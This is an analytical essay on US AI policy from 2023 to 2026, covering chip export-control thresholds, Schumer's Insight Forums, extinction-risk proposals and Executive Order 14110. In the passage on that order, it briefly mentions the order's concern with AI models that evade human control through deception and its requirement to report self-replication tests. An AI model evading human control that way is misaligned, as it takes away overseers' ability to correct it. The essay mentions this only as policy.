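The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. In practice, the score is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. This puts arithmetic at different bit lengths on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800. If a chip has several scores, the highest counts. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. Its area figure includes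 only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Data center chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License required, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License required, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and review |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and review |

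In the review zone, a seller had to notify BIS before its first shipment under an order. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a license. Sales to military users did not qualify. The rule did not cover chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is about 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.0. The chip narrowly exceeds both thresholds for the strictest category. The A800 has the same processing power, so it falls in that category too.

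### The H20 and the review zone

Nvidia soon had three new chips for China. The most powerful, the H20, runs at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the same score and the reported densities.

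| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | The limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400, and 3.2 for density |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | 3.2 for density |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 |

Allen told The Wire China that the H20 was at the top of what the review zone allowed, so the government could still block sales case by case. On these figures he was wrong, because the H20 fell 32 points below the zone and the rule did not require Nvidia to give notice. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". The government had other powers, however. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, but the administration let sales resume within months.

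Allen also said he knew of nobody who thought the H20 was as good as the H800. That view was reasonable for training, but SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new chips was more than 20 percent faster than even the unrestricted H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* identifies that chip as the H20. A chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 has very fast memory. BIS's new tests closed one gap, but neither measured memory speed, which left Nvidia room to design for it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* reports an analyst's estimate that sales were growing by 50 percent every quarter.

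### Lithography and third countries

A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), extended American export rules to one class of foreign-made lithography machine if it contained any controlled American content. Foreign-made goods normally fall under those rules only if such content exceeds a set share. Allen said the change effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC needed, and would make it harder for SMIC to double or triple its 7 nm capacity.

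Estimates since then suggest that the change came too late to prevent that. An independent analyst whom Allen cited expected SMIC to own enough DUV machines, all legally bought, by the end of 2023 to make more than 50,000 advanced wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure is nearly four times what Allen's source reported for 2023. Both numbers are outsiders' estimates, and the rule may still have kept SMIC from growing faster.

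BIS also extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad and to 43 more countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. It took no action on renting computing power from foreign data centers beyond asking cloud providers for comments.

### The center's influence on the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had now acted on two of the gaps that Allen had described in May, Nvidia's near-limit chips and Chinese subsidiaries abroad. This does not show that BIS acted because of him. BIS attributed the changes to open-source reporting, public comments, intelligence, its own experience with the rules, talks with allies and work with its technical advisory committee. It said "credible open source reporting" had alerted it to the foreign subsidiaries, but did not say whose. Allen's report would fit that description, as would many news articles.

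Nvidia sold the A800 openly, so officials did not need a think tank to discover it. Raimondo later warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and give China AI capability, she would control it the next day. The Huawei report can hardly have shaped the update, because it appeared in the same month and BIS had been reviewing its rules for a year. The Wire China called Allen one of Washington's most influential analysts on the subject, which is evidence of his standing but little evidence that his work affected the update.

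A later rule also followed his advice in part. In the Huawei report he had warned that the controls did not cover machines American firms made abroad, and that Dutch and Japanese law had no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that rule to chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, the bureau also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 companies to the Entity List. This time, at least, the advice came well before the decision, but the loophole was already well known in the industry.

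Allen had less success with allied countries. In the Huawei report he wanted South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union to join the controls, and allies to adopt laws covering know-how and overseas subsidiaries. The October update could do none of this, because BIS can extend the reach of American law but has no power over another country's. The center had published a separate report on allied views of the controls, *The Post-October 7 World*, in September 2023.

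### The industry's objections

Many companies and trade groups had told BIS that controls without allied support would be harmful and ineffective. They said foreign suppliers would take the lost sales, and foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid American rules. BIS replied that it was seeking international agreement but that the threat was too urgent to wait for it.

Allen's own evidence supports much of the first complaint. One of his sources said that Japanese toolmakers had been "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" as American firms withdrew. But Allen drew the opposite conclusion, that the allies had to be brought in. In the Wire China interview, he treated the lack of allied controls as the Commerce Department's best defense of its lenient licensing. The zero-content rule for lithography makes the second complaint more serious, since a Dutch manufacturer can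 now lose a sale because of a single controlled American part.

Other commenters said that sales in China pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. BIS agreed that the trade mattered, but said military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which sales are purely civilian. It also acknowledged that the controls might help Chinese suppliers and promised to watch for this. It rejected the complaint that only a few specialists could understand the rules, but it simplified the chip formula. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, was still filing objections and suggestions on the equipment controls in *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected the new rules that April.

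### Policy under Trump

After the update, Allen was asked whether the controls would survive a second Trump presidency. He said he did not expect a Republican administration to roll them back, because few Republican leaders wanted looser controls on China. That was a sensible forecast at the time, since Trump's first administration had restricted Huawei and SMIC and Biden had built on its work.

It proved wrong about AI chips. In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum the control thresholds permit. However, Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Chinese version of its newer Blackwell design.

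The Council on Foreign Relations, which published that analysis, wants to keep the controls because it thinks Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is more doubtful, citing the spread of Chinese self-sufficiency beyond Huawei and SMIC. ChangXin, a memory maker, went from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world market in five years. The two positions are partly compatible, since China can be far behind in the best AI chips while replacing American suppliers in much of the rest of the industry.

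Trump's decisions let China buy a chip far above the American limits but not the newer B30A. Allen told The Wire China in 2023 that selling China almost everything and selling it almost nothing were both coherent policies. He said the "worst of all possible worlds" was to keep signaling an intent to hold China back while still supplying what it needed to become independent of American technology.

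## Schumer's AI framework, the Insight Forums and the October 2023 executive order

The chip controls limited what China could buy but not the AI systems that American companies were building. In the summer and autumn of 2023, Congress and the White House considered whether to limit those systems too. The center played a smaller part in that debate than in the one over chips.

### The speech at CSIS

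On June 21, 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer presented the SAFE Innovation framework, his principles for AI legislation, at CSIS. Thomas Pritzker, the chair of CSIS, said Schumer had chosen CSIS because it is a bipartisan national security think tank, according to a transcript from CSIS (2023). Allen interviewed Schumer after the speech and asked who had helped write the framework. Schumer named his own staff and the more than 100 groups they had consulted. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the center helped write it.

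Schumer put innovation first and called it his "North Star". He argued that safeguards would serve it, because a frightened public might otherwise turn against AI altogether. The letters of SAFE stand for four further aims:

- Security covered the country and its workers. Schumer wanted to keep foreign adversaries and criminal groups from misusing American AI. He also wanted to prepare for job losses, since Congress had been far too slow to help people who lost work to globalization.
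- Accountability meant rules against companies that use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or discriminate in hiring. It also meant credit and payment for artists and writers whose work others use.
- Foundations meant democratic ones. Schumer feared fabricated campaign videos as early as the 2024 elections, and he feared that China would set the world's norms for AI if the United States did not.
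- Explainability meant that users should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from.

He thought explainability might be the hardest of the four. He also ruled out forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, which would expose their intellectual property. Companies would therefore need another way to explain their systems, though he acknowledged that even experts cannot always explain the answers these systems give. He said the government must ensure fair competition and that two or three companies should not dominate the industry, but he did not say how to prevent this. He raised questions about other matters, such as the balance between open and proprietary AI, without taking a position.

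Schumer's second proposal was a series of "AI Insight Forums" that would put experts who disagreed around one table. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator gets five minutes for questions, often on unrelated subjects. Schumer thought AI would have changed by the time Congress learned enough from such hearings to act. The regular committees would still write the bills.

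Allen asked how the plan compared with regulation in Europe and China, and when legislation would come. Schumer replied that no foreign proposal had "captured the imagination of the world" and that his timeline was months, not years. Allen called the framework a "genuine landmark in the history of American politics", although it did not yet include a bill. He discussed the speech again two days later in a podcast episode, "Schumer's AI Vision", which is listed among the publications on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page.

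### Nine closed meetings

Schumer held the forums with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded who attended and what they discussed.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 22 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | The workforce | 15 |
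| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 |

The opening forum drew the most criticism. More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions, and the press could not attend. About 60 percent of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

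Schumer defended the format outside the room that day, describing a diverse group whose members had spoken to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). That candor may justify keeping reporters out, but it does not explain why the industry had so many of the seats.

Later forums were more balanced. Of the 108 places at the first six, industry had 44, civil society nearly 40 and universities 14. The organizers asked guests for written statements of up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Several became public, so outsiders can read what some participants wanted, but not how the senators responded.

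Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Bourgon, who heads a research institute concerned with human extinction from AI, gave a figure in the double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Russell was one participant with strong views of his own, and there is no public tally of the answers to check his account against.

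Allen was the only person from the center on Miller's lists. He attended the ninth forum, which Miller judged perhaps the least balanced. It included two civil liberties groups and one labor union alongside many technology and defense companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft.

Allen's contribution was about getting the military to use more AI. *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* argued that the Pentagon's own policies and processes held it back more than the state of the technology did. Allen asked Congress to pay for computing infrastructure that all the armed services could share, so that each weapons program did not have to build its own. He also wanted dedicated budget programs for a few important uses of AI, such as cheap autonomous drones. He wanted to make it easier for combatant commands, which run operations in the field, to test new systems and supply data to their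 developers. He also called for careers in which technical skill led to promotion.

He proposed no rules for companies that develop AI. His statement also did not address the civil liberties groups' main complaint, that safeguards on government AI contained sweeping exemptions for defense and intelligence agencies.

### Extinction risk and licensing

The center had written about catastrophic risk, though nobody from it attended the forum on that subject. On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In June, Allen discussed the statement's effect in *AI Warnings Changed Everything*, an episode of the podcast The Truth of the Matter. On July 10, Michael Frank, a senior fellow at the center, published a longer argument with CSIS, *Managing Existential Risk from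 AI without Undercutting Innovation*.

Frank thought Congress should start with existential risk because the subject had support in both parties, which he expected to erode if lawmakers began with more divisive issues. He also argued that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, and gave the example of NASA, which spends about $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. Finally, he thought starting with the worst harms would help prevent overregulation. The European Union's AI Act instead sorted applications of AI by risk, and he thought it would do little about catastrophes while depriving Europe of some of AI's benefits.

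He admitted that there were few mature ideas for limiting extinction risk, and his own were also undeveloped. He suggested that Congress could require AI companies above a certain size or level of risk to appoint a chief AI safety officer, and that people who worked on the most advanced systems could earn safety certificates, as aerospace manufacturers do. His model for technical rules was Microsoft's decision to limit the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones produced strange answers. It is hard to see how such a limit would contain a system capable of causing extinction.

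Frank's "quick wins" for federal agencies were mostly about other problems. He suggested disclosure of AI-generated content in campaign ads and warnings about the limits of large chatbots. He also wanted the Commerce Department to bar organizations in countries such as China and Russia from using American language models, including open-source ones. Anyone can download an open-source model, so the ban would be very hard to enforce unless the government also restricted publication.

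Allen went further on September 19, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Advanced Technology*, he proposed requiring a license for the most advanced models and a "Know Your Customer" rule for cloud companies when developers use their machines for such models. The second idea comes from banking, where institutions must verify their customers' identities. He did not say which models would need a license, who would issue it or on what grounds the issuer could refuse.

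Most of his testimony on dangers was about people misusing technology. He described how falling costs had put armed drones, engineered pathogens and convincing forgeries within reach of small groups. Frank's subject was broader, and his first principle was that regulation should not protect established companies from new competitors. A licensing regime can give them that protection, because OpenAI or Google can afford the paperwork more easily than a startup can. Neither man addressed the other's argument in these two pieces. CSIS takes no policy positions, so they did not need to agree, but a senator seeking the center's advice would have found two different approaches.

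### Executive Order 14110

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. The order also covered workers, civil rights, privacy and immigration. A president cannot create new legal powers by executive order, so the duties it placed on companies needed a basis in existing law. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

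Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition covers models even if they have safeguards against such uses.

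Companies had to describe their training plans and their security. They also had to say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and how they protected them. They had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies were to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. These provisions did not give the government power to block a model's release.

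The order also set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Department could replace.

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast internal connections | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

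Suppose a company trains a language model on 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 days. Nvidia rates each chip at 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed. The total is:

10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of the main threshold, and the company would have to train for about two and a half years to reach it. If the data were mainly biological sequences, the company would pass the lower threshold in less than a day. A cluster just large enough to require reporting, equal to about 320,000 A100s, could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days.

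Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud computing. He told the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could aid cyberattacks. They would also have to pass on similar reports from foreign companies that resold their services. Until the department set its own definition, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold.

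This relates to the cloud gap that Allen had identified in May, which the October 2023 update had left open for rented computing power. Under the proposed rule, a provider would only have had to report the customer, so the government would have learned about some of what Chinese developers rented but would not have stopped any of it. It would not have covered a Chinese company that used its own subsidiary's data center in India or rented from a cloud company with no American supplier. A foreign customer who rented the 10,000 chips in the example would also have gone unreported, because both the training run and the cluster were too small.

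Allen had asked for a customer-identification rule six weeks before the order. The order also called for one, covering foreign resellers, but did not include the licensing he wanted. BIS was already asking cloud companies for comments on the subject, and an order this long takes months to draft, so the timing is not evidence that Allen influenced it.

### The center's response to the order

The center published little about the order itself. In the week Biden signed it, Frank and two colleagues from other CSIS programs, James Lewis and Emily Benson, wrote a short commentary, *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for a New American Security, a rival think tank, published its response the same day as the order (CNAS, 2023).

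Lewis, Benson and Frank called the order levelheaded and approved of its avoiding phrases like "existential risk". It was odd for Frank to sign this, since less than four months earlier he had urged Congress to start with that risk. The praise was also only half right, because the order omits the phrase but includes deceptive evasion of human control in its definition of a dual-use model, and such evasion is the central fear of many people who worry about extinction.

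Their other judgements were better. They described much of the order as a work plan, because it told agencies to study problems such as discrimination and job loss but did not resolve them. They doubted it could be enforced without industry support. They identified Congress as the biggest obstacle to safer AI, since an executive order can use only the powers that Congress has already granted.

Frank returned to extinction risk in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, on the international AI safety summit held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. He mostly reported the views of others, including delegates who considered existing systems fairly easy to control and civil society groups that thought the focus on advanced models served corporate interests. He himself warned that policymakers underestimated how angry some of these groups had become.

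In January 2024 the center reviewed the year in *2024 AI Policy Forecast* (Allen and Adamson, 2024). Allen and Adamson reported that existential risk had become a mainstream concern of governments, but did not assess how large the risk was. They also wrote that the October 2023 executive order required developers to test their models and report the findings before release. This overstated the order's reporting provisions, which set no deadline tied to release.

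Despite its title, the forecast mostly looked back at 2023 and closed with ten questions for the coming year. Allen and Adamson asked whether Congress could pass comprehensive AI legislation in an election year, how outside red-teaming would work and whether the best open-source models would remain available. They also raised the conflict of interest when AI companies help write their own rules. That concern applied, more mildly, to the center itself. On the forecast's CSIS page, the center thanked the Wadhwani Foundation, whose founder runs AI companies, for making the report possible.

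### From reporting duties to voluntary access

Congress did not pass comprehensive AI legislation in 2024. When the last forums met, industry and policymakers had hoped for significant groundwork that year, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). In May 2024, eleven months after his speech at CSIS, Schumer and his three co-hosts published a roadmap, the U.S. Senate's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was a guide for committees, not a bill. Some technology experts called it "pathetic", according to Schimpf's *In AI We Trust?* (2024).

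President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Because its reporting duties depended on presidential authority, he could remove them without a vote in Congress.

Some ideas from Biden's order returned in a weaker form in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order also treats the most advanced models as potential dual-use tools that the government should see early. But it only encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before release, as Defense One (2026) reported. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and the White House had dropped one version after companies complained of overregulation. The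 order also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing on AI products, which rules out what Allen had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

As of late 2026, the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and much of the debate is now about state laws passed in the meantime. In December 2025 Trump attacked several of these laws in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and called for working with Congress on a national standard. The next day Aalok Mehta, by then the center's director, published a commentary arguing that targeting state laws would undermine American leadership in technology. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal framework, which the center discussed on CSIS's *AI Policy Podcast*.
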